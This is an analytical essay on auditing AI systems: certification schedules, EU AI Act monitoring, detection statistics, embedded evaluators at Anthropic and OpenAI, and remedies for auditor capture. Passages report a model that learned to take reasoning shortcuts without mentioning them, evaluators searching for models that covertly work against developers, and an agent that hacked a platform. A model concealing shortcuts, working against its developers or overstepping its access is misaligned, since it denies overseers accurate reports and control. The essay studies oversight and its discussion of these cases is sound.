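A certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, lasts 12 months but stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells AI customer service agents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists quarterly third-party tests for harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, and for answers outside the agent's intended scope. By comparison, a certificate for an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 typically lasts three years,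 with annual surveillance audits, according to Sprinto's *Certification Frequency*.

With quarterly tests, a fault that appears at a random moment will exist for an average of six and a half weeks before the next test. If each test has a 40% chance of missing it, as in the earlier example of 1,000 hiring systems, the average delay before it is found rises to about three and a half months. This estimate is optimistic, because a test that misses a fault once may miss it every time for the same reason. If the company updates its agent weekly, testers will see only about one version in 13.

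Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires post-market monitoring of high-risk systems. Under the current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

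| | AIUC-1 | Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | AIUC tests the agent and an accredited firm reviews its controls | The provider |
| How often | Tests every quarter, controls every year | Throughout the system's lifetime, with no fixed interval |
| Main evidence on behaviour | Designed tests, including attacks | Data on performance from customers and other sources |
| Status | Voluntary | Legal duty |

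Post-market monitoring is better at catching a slow decline in ordinary use, while quarterly test attacks are better at finding a weakness that no criminal has exploited yet. But under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, the provider monitors its own product, so this monitoring alone gives outsiders no independent opinion. A provider that chooses a measure too insensitive to detect a decline may honestly report that nothing has changed.

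The template for monitoring plans is also late. The Commission was originally supposed to adopt a binding one by February 2026, but under the amended Act it will instead issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Meanwhile, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* reports that the monitoring duty began on 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. The main requirements for those systems don't apply until 2 August 2028, so providers have to monitor compliance with them for two years before they take effect.

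A serious incident also triggers duties under Article 73 of the Act. The provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 if someone has died, or within two if it involves a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps auditors, because a hurried fix can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

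### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and 1% of its answers are seriously wrong. The clinic wants to know if an update doubles that rate. It chooses a test with an 80% chance of detecting the increase (80% power) and a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The number of answers it must check in each period is approximately

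n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this gives

7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

A company that handles a million questions a day collects 2,300 answers in under four minutes. If the clinic handles 300 a month, collecting that many takes almost eight months after the update. By then, about 46 patients will have received seriously wrong answers, 23 more than at the old rate. Checking the answers at two minutes each also takes 77 hours of work for each period.

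The clinic has better options. It could look only for large changes, since detecting a jump from 1% to 5% takes roughly 280 answers, less than a month's worth. It could also run a fixed set of questions after every update. This is faster than waiting for patients to ask, but it may miss problems with questions the clinic didn't think of. The clinic should also investigate any single answer that could have killed someone, whatever the statistics show.

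Clinics can pool their results too. Twenty clinics of this size would collect 2,300 answers in about 12 days, but the average could hide a fault in how one clinic had set up its chatbot. For financial firms, AIUC recommends both pooled assurance, with notices of changes from providers, and a separate assessment by each firm of the system it uses.

Checking more often creates a statistical problem for large companies as well. If an auditor runs a test at the 5% level every week and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

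1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

even if the system never changes. The auditor can set a stricter threshold to keep the yearly risk at 5%, but would then need about 5,100 answers a week to detect the same doubling. Continuous auditing therefore works best where there is a lot of data and a computer can recognise a failure, such as a refund above the permitted limit.

### The objections to constant checking

Constant checking means storing more of what people say and do. The clinic's patients may have described symptoms they have told nobody else about, and an auditor who wants to compare this month with last month needs to keep the records from both. Mökander expects privacy law to limit auditors' access to evidence. AIUC warns that keeping a model's written reasoning can expose personal or legally privileged information, and recommends recording what the system received, did and caused instead. Those records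 can be just as private, so auditors should also use samples, remove names and delete the text once they have graded it. Article 72 exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces that use AI. This protects investigations but also removes evidence about some of the systems that can do people the most harm.

If most alerts are false, staff will start closing them unread, and the control will be documented but no longer work. An auditor can check for this by counting how many alerts led to an investigation and measuring how quickly staff closed the rest. A few alerts tied to serious failures are probably more useful than a dashboard with 200 measures.

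Auditors who watch a system every day can become part of its operation. The company may stop looking for faults because it expects the auditor to find them, and the auditor may end up judging a fix they suggested. AIUC-1 already comes close to this, because AIUC's team helps clients remedy gaps before testing their agents (Sigman, 2026, *What is AIUC-1*). Mökander describes a tension between the independence that audits require and the cooperation that makes them work best. A reasonable division is for the auditor to report exceptions and the company to decide on releases and repairs, with somebody else reviewing any advice the auditor gave.

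The most serious objection is that companies will tune their systems to whatever auditors measure. A chatbot maker that knows the quarterly questions can train its model to answer them well without improving anything else. Training can also distort a measure by accident. In a training run Google described in October 2026, a mistaken penalty on shortcuts in a model's written reasoning led the model to take more shortcuts without mentioning them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and run tests where the company can't observe them. Auditors can also replace some questions each quarter and use the yearly review to measure something the automated checks leave out. If the familiar scores keep improving but the new ones don't, the company has probably been tuning its product to the tests more than making it better.

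## Who should audit, with what access and powers

Combined audits make an auditor's independence harder to protect. The auditor needs some distance from the company to keep future test questions secret, but also has to interview managers to learn why they released a faulty model.

Anyone can test a public chatbot without its maker's permission, but only the company can open its incident files or let an engineer describe a failed test. It can therefore negotiate the terms of a governance review before the review starts. Tests before release also require its consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

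A company may also agree to an audit only if it controls what the auditor writes. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this prominently, but readers still couldn't tell what it would have written without that condition.

Few teams have the skills both to test system outputs and to review governance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attacks, while assurance professionals can assess controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge everything. The people who know most about training frontier models have usually done it at a frontier company, so the best-qualified auditors may be auditing former colleagues.

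### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

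Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Their work had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies give it free access to their models. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion more clearly than the operational one, because Anthropic supplies it with desks, laptops and access, and could withdraw them.

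METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave the first indication of how these terms work. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

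METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms were clearly better than those it had with OpenAI in June. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert's opinion would be most useful on such evidence, but the redactions prevent other experts from giving one.

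If METR finds a problem, it can publish the finding but cannot make Anthropic act on it. In May, before the embedding began, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's argument about models that automate research and development, one of the report as METR first received it and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers could compare METR's opinion before and after the expected changes, but a company can improve an argument without making its models safer.

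Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

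A firm that buys a company's product, earns fees from the company and judges its safety has several reasons to stay on good terms with it. This applies to Accenture even though it is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's money.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations:

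- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception.
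- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The team can read models' raw reasoning, transcripts from earlier training and tests, and safety documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

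Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish results only for released models. Transluce will also have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house. If that model behaved worse than the public ones, the public would not learn it from this report. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it.

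*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that, under its terms, it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction matters especially for governance review. Suppose an engineer mentions that a manager ignored a monitor's alerts. If OpenAI won't attest to this and Apollo can't find the alerts, Apollo may report that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

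Auditors should corroborate what an engineer tells them in an interview before relying on it, since the engineer may be wrong. Ordinary corroboration doesn't need the company's permission. The AstraZeneca auditors got their richest information from follow-up questions, and an auditor inside OpenAI could learn just as much that way but be unable to publish it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain its conditions and limits as essential.

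Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has an unusual conflict of interest when the company it assesses might buy it, though Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour.

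### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use
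2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working
4. have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems

The third layer is a governance review of operating effectiveness. An auditor could also test a control directly, for instance by feeding a monitor examples of bad behaviour to see whether it raises an alert. But the accord does not specify which tests to run, so an auditor who only read the monitoring team's records might claim to have completed the review.

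The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Desai notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December each company committed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

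The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December for a two-year audit and still meet the deadline. An auditor hired that day would have a month before the board committee's target date, which is barely enough for the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels. The first committee meetings will probably have to rely on what the companies' own staff report.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. That seems to overstate what the pilots cover, because they focus on alignment and safeguards, while the accord also covers risks such as chemical and biological threats. Even if all four assessments are good, some of the company's controls may still lack an external check.

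The table compares these voluntary arrangements, with Transluce as the example at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | The company that hires the auditor |
| What the auditor may see | Roughly what an employee can | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents | Not specified beyond the controls to be assessed |
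| Who may redact | Anthropic | OpenAI | Left to each contract |
| What the public gets | METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing | A report on released models only | No public report among the four layers |
| What follows a bad finding | METR can publish it | The board committee gets the full findings | The board committee should ensure a fix |
| Kind of evidence | Access allows both; neither is compulsory | Output tests and a review of OpenAI's testing | Governance review; output tests optional |

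None of the three gives the auditor power to delay a release. The accord sets the clearest duty to respond to a bad finding, but that duty falls on the company's own board.

### What California and Illinois require

Companies cannot opt out of a state law as they can a voluntary arrangement. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers.

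Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that will help them decide. The law relies on companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then have powers to verify the companies' claims.

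Suppose a developer's framework promises that its staff will test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks. The state learns of this promise through disclosure, and may learn from an incident report that a model broke into somebody's server anyway. An official can then ask whether the developer ran the tests and what they found. But if the developer skipped the tests and no incident followed, the state might never have a reason to ask unless a whistleblower on the developer's staff reported the missing tests.

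SB 53 produces more governance evidence than test results, and it doesn't require a yearly independent audit. Singer and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's effect also depends heavily on how detailed the state expects a developer's framework to be.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor and legislature finalized the law in July. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Developers covered by the law will not be able to decline an audit the way Anthropic declined the British institute's test.

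SB 315 follows the general model of California's law, in which companies write and publish safety frameworks. Its audits will therefore probably be mainly governance reviews of whether a company keeps to its framework. Auditors would probably test outputs where the framework commits the company to such tests or where they doubt the company's results. Such audits would be useful, but a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. There will be no evidence on how the audits work in practice until at least 2028, and by then the auditors hired under the accord may have established how audits are usually done.

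### Depth against capture

Supporters of embedding evaluators argue that outsiders have tested models too late and too narrowly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators often received a model shortly before its public release, although some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using it in-house. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. For example, even a perfect monitor is little help if the company doesn't run it on every copy of the model in use.

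Apollo's example is the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked a platform where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it. Anthropic makes a similar case for governance evidence, arguing that an embedded evaluator can follow the decisions that shape a model and talk to the people who make them.

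Critics object that auditors who are close enough to see everything may become reluctant to report it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that "the auditors get their badge, and their desk", enjoy the Friday drinks and almost become friends with the staff, which makes the staff harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

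Auditors may have friends at a company before they are given access to it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

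*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. Twelve research organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman identifies names that recur across their boards and argues that many belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. The head of Guidelight, one of these organisations, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

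These ties can bias auditors in different directions. A friend at Anthropic might make an auditor more lenient, but a donor who worries about AI catastrophe may prefer an auditor who finds danger. The shared background is still a problem, because people who have read the same papers and moved in the same circles may overlook the same faults. For example, someone who has spent years on rogue AI might not think to ask how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers.

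In response to fears of censorship, Amodei says Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo is unconvinced and told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

METR's November report gives some support to each side. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions and describe the gaps. But the reason for the redactions was partly commercial, as Edwards predicted, because the information could help competitors. Readers have to trust METR on conclusions whose best evidence they can't see, so its independence matters more than it would in an unredacted report.

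Amodei's comparison with banking is also weaker than it sounds. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, who works for a public authority with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic answers that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify but do not replace it. That reasonably describes what METR can do now, but the role is more modest than the comparison suggests.

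It is too early to know whether embedding captures auditors, because the first embedded team has been in place for less than two months. Researchers could look for capture by giving a sample of the team's evidence to a second team that has never worked at the company. If the embedded team repeatedly judged the same evidence more leniently, it should be replaced or its members rotated. Companies could reduce the risk by keeping some testers outside to probe the public product with questions nobody inside has seen.

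### Accreditation

An accreditation body checks that auditors are competent and impartial before they sell their services. Desai argues that the industry needs minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent quality reviews. These requirements would answer some basic questions that the accord leaves open, and would prevent a developer from presenting the work of a friendly consultancy with no relevant experience as an independent audit.

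Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. Rules that require accreditation would bring firms like hers more customers and keep out some competitors. Her argument may still be right, but her stake in it is relevant, as is METR's or Apollo's when either argues for deeper access.

Desai also warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the firm helped design the controls it reviews. The AIUC-1 programme, which she praises, comes uncomfortably close to this arrangement, and Schellman depends on AIUC for its accreditation. An accreditor with no stake in the audits or the standard would be more convincing.

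Accreditation also does not guarantee careful work. The accounting profession has long had licences and peer review, yet it has had to warn about hurried SOC 2 reports. Badly chosen requirements could exclude the people who are best at testing models. A nonprofit team that can catch a model hiding its reasoning may have no experience of certifying management systems, and a certifier may not be able to test models this way. It would be better to accredit people for particular tasks and require a lead auditor to show that the team can do every task the audit requires.

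### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period stops people from moving straight between a company and its auditor. After the Enron scandal, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if anyone in certain top jobs at the company had worked on its audit within the previous year. The rule makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job.

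OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules work best against a specific deal, such as an assessor softening a report while applying for a job at the company. They do less about a general hope of working at a frontier company in a few years, and nothing about an old friendship. They also would not stop a company from buying the organization that evaluates it, so an agreement should cover takeovers too.

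Long bans on working anywhere in the industry shrink a field that is already short of specialists. Even the experts who advise governments change jobs quickly. Of the people who contributed to the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives reports of AI incidents. A one-year ban on auditing a former employer, with full disclosure of older ties, seems a better balance than a long industry-wide ban.

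### Payment through a third party

When a company pays its own auditor, honesty can be expensive. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another five years. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the expected cost of writing it is

0.3 × 5 × $1 million = $1.5 million

There are few frontier developers, so an audit firm can't easily replace a client it loses. If the firm softens a report, it may face no consequences for years, and none at all if no one finds out.

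Developers could instead pay into a common fund, whose managers would choose each auditor and pay a fixed fee regardless of the findings. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing all six signatories of the accord at that level would cost the fund about $6 million or more. That is far less than the $1 billion Anthropic expects to invest with Accenture.

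Unusually good evidence supports this remedy, though it comes from another industry. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

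The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A second person can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgement about whether a model's reasoning is honest. But the false reports show what can happen when auditors depend on the people they audit, and AI companies can also choose their auditors.

METR and Transluce refuse payment for these assessments, but they still rely on donors to pay their staff, and Bak-Coleman's criticism is about those donors. A large charity can also use a common fund, but it would need rules that stop any donor from choosing the auditor or the questions.

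### A public overseer

Under any of these remedies, the public still cannot tell whether a redaction was justified. A public overseer could read the full report and decide. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does something similar for financial audits. It inspects samples of accounting firms' audits of listed companies and can fine a firm or bar it from doing such audits.

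An overseer of AI auditors could keep a register of qualified auditors, assign them to companies and repeat a sample of their tests. It could also receive every unredacted report and publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. Companies would keep their secrets from competitors, and readers of METR's reports would no longer have to rely on METR alone. Transluce's pilot has a private version of this arrangement, in which a board committee receives the complete findings, but that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

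The overseer would need expert staff and the will to use its powers. New York City's experience with hiring audits is a warning, because the responsible agency missed most of the potential problems in the audits it checked. The federal government seems unlikely to take on this role for now, because Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves. A state could start sooner. Illinois will need someone to judge the quality of its first audits in 2028, and by then California's officials will have spent two years checking what companies disclose.
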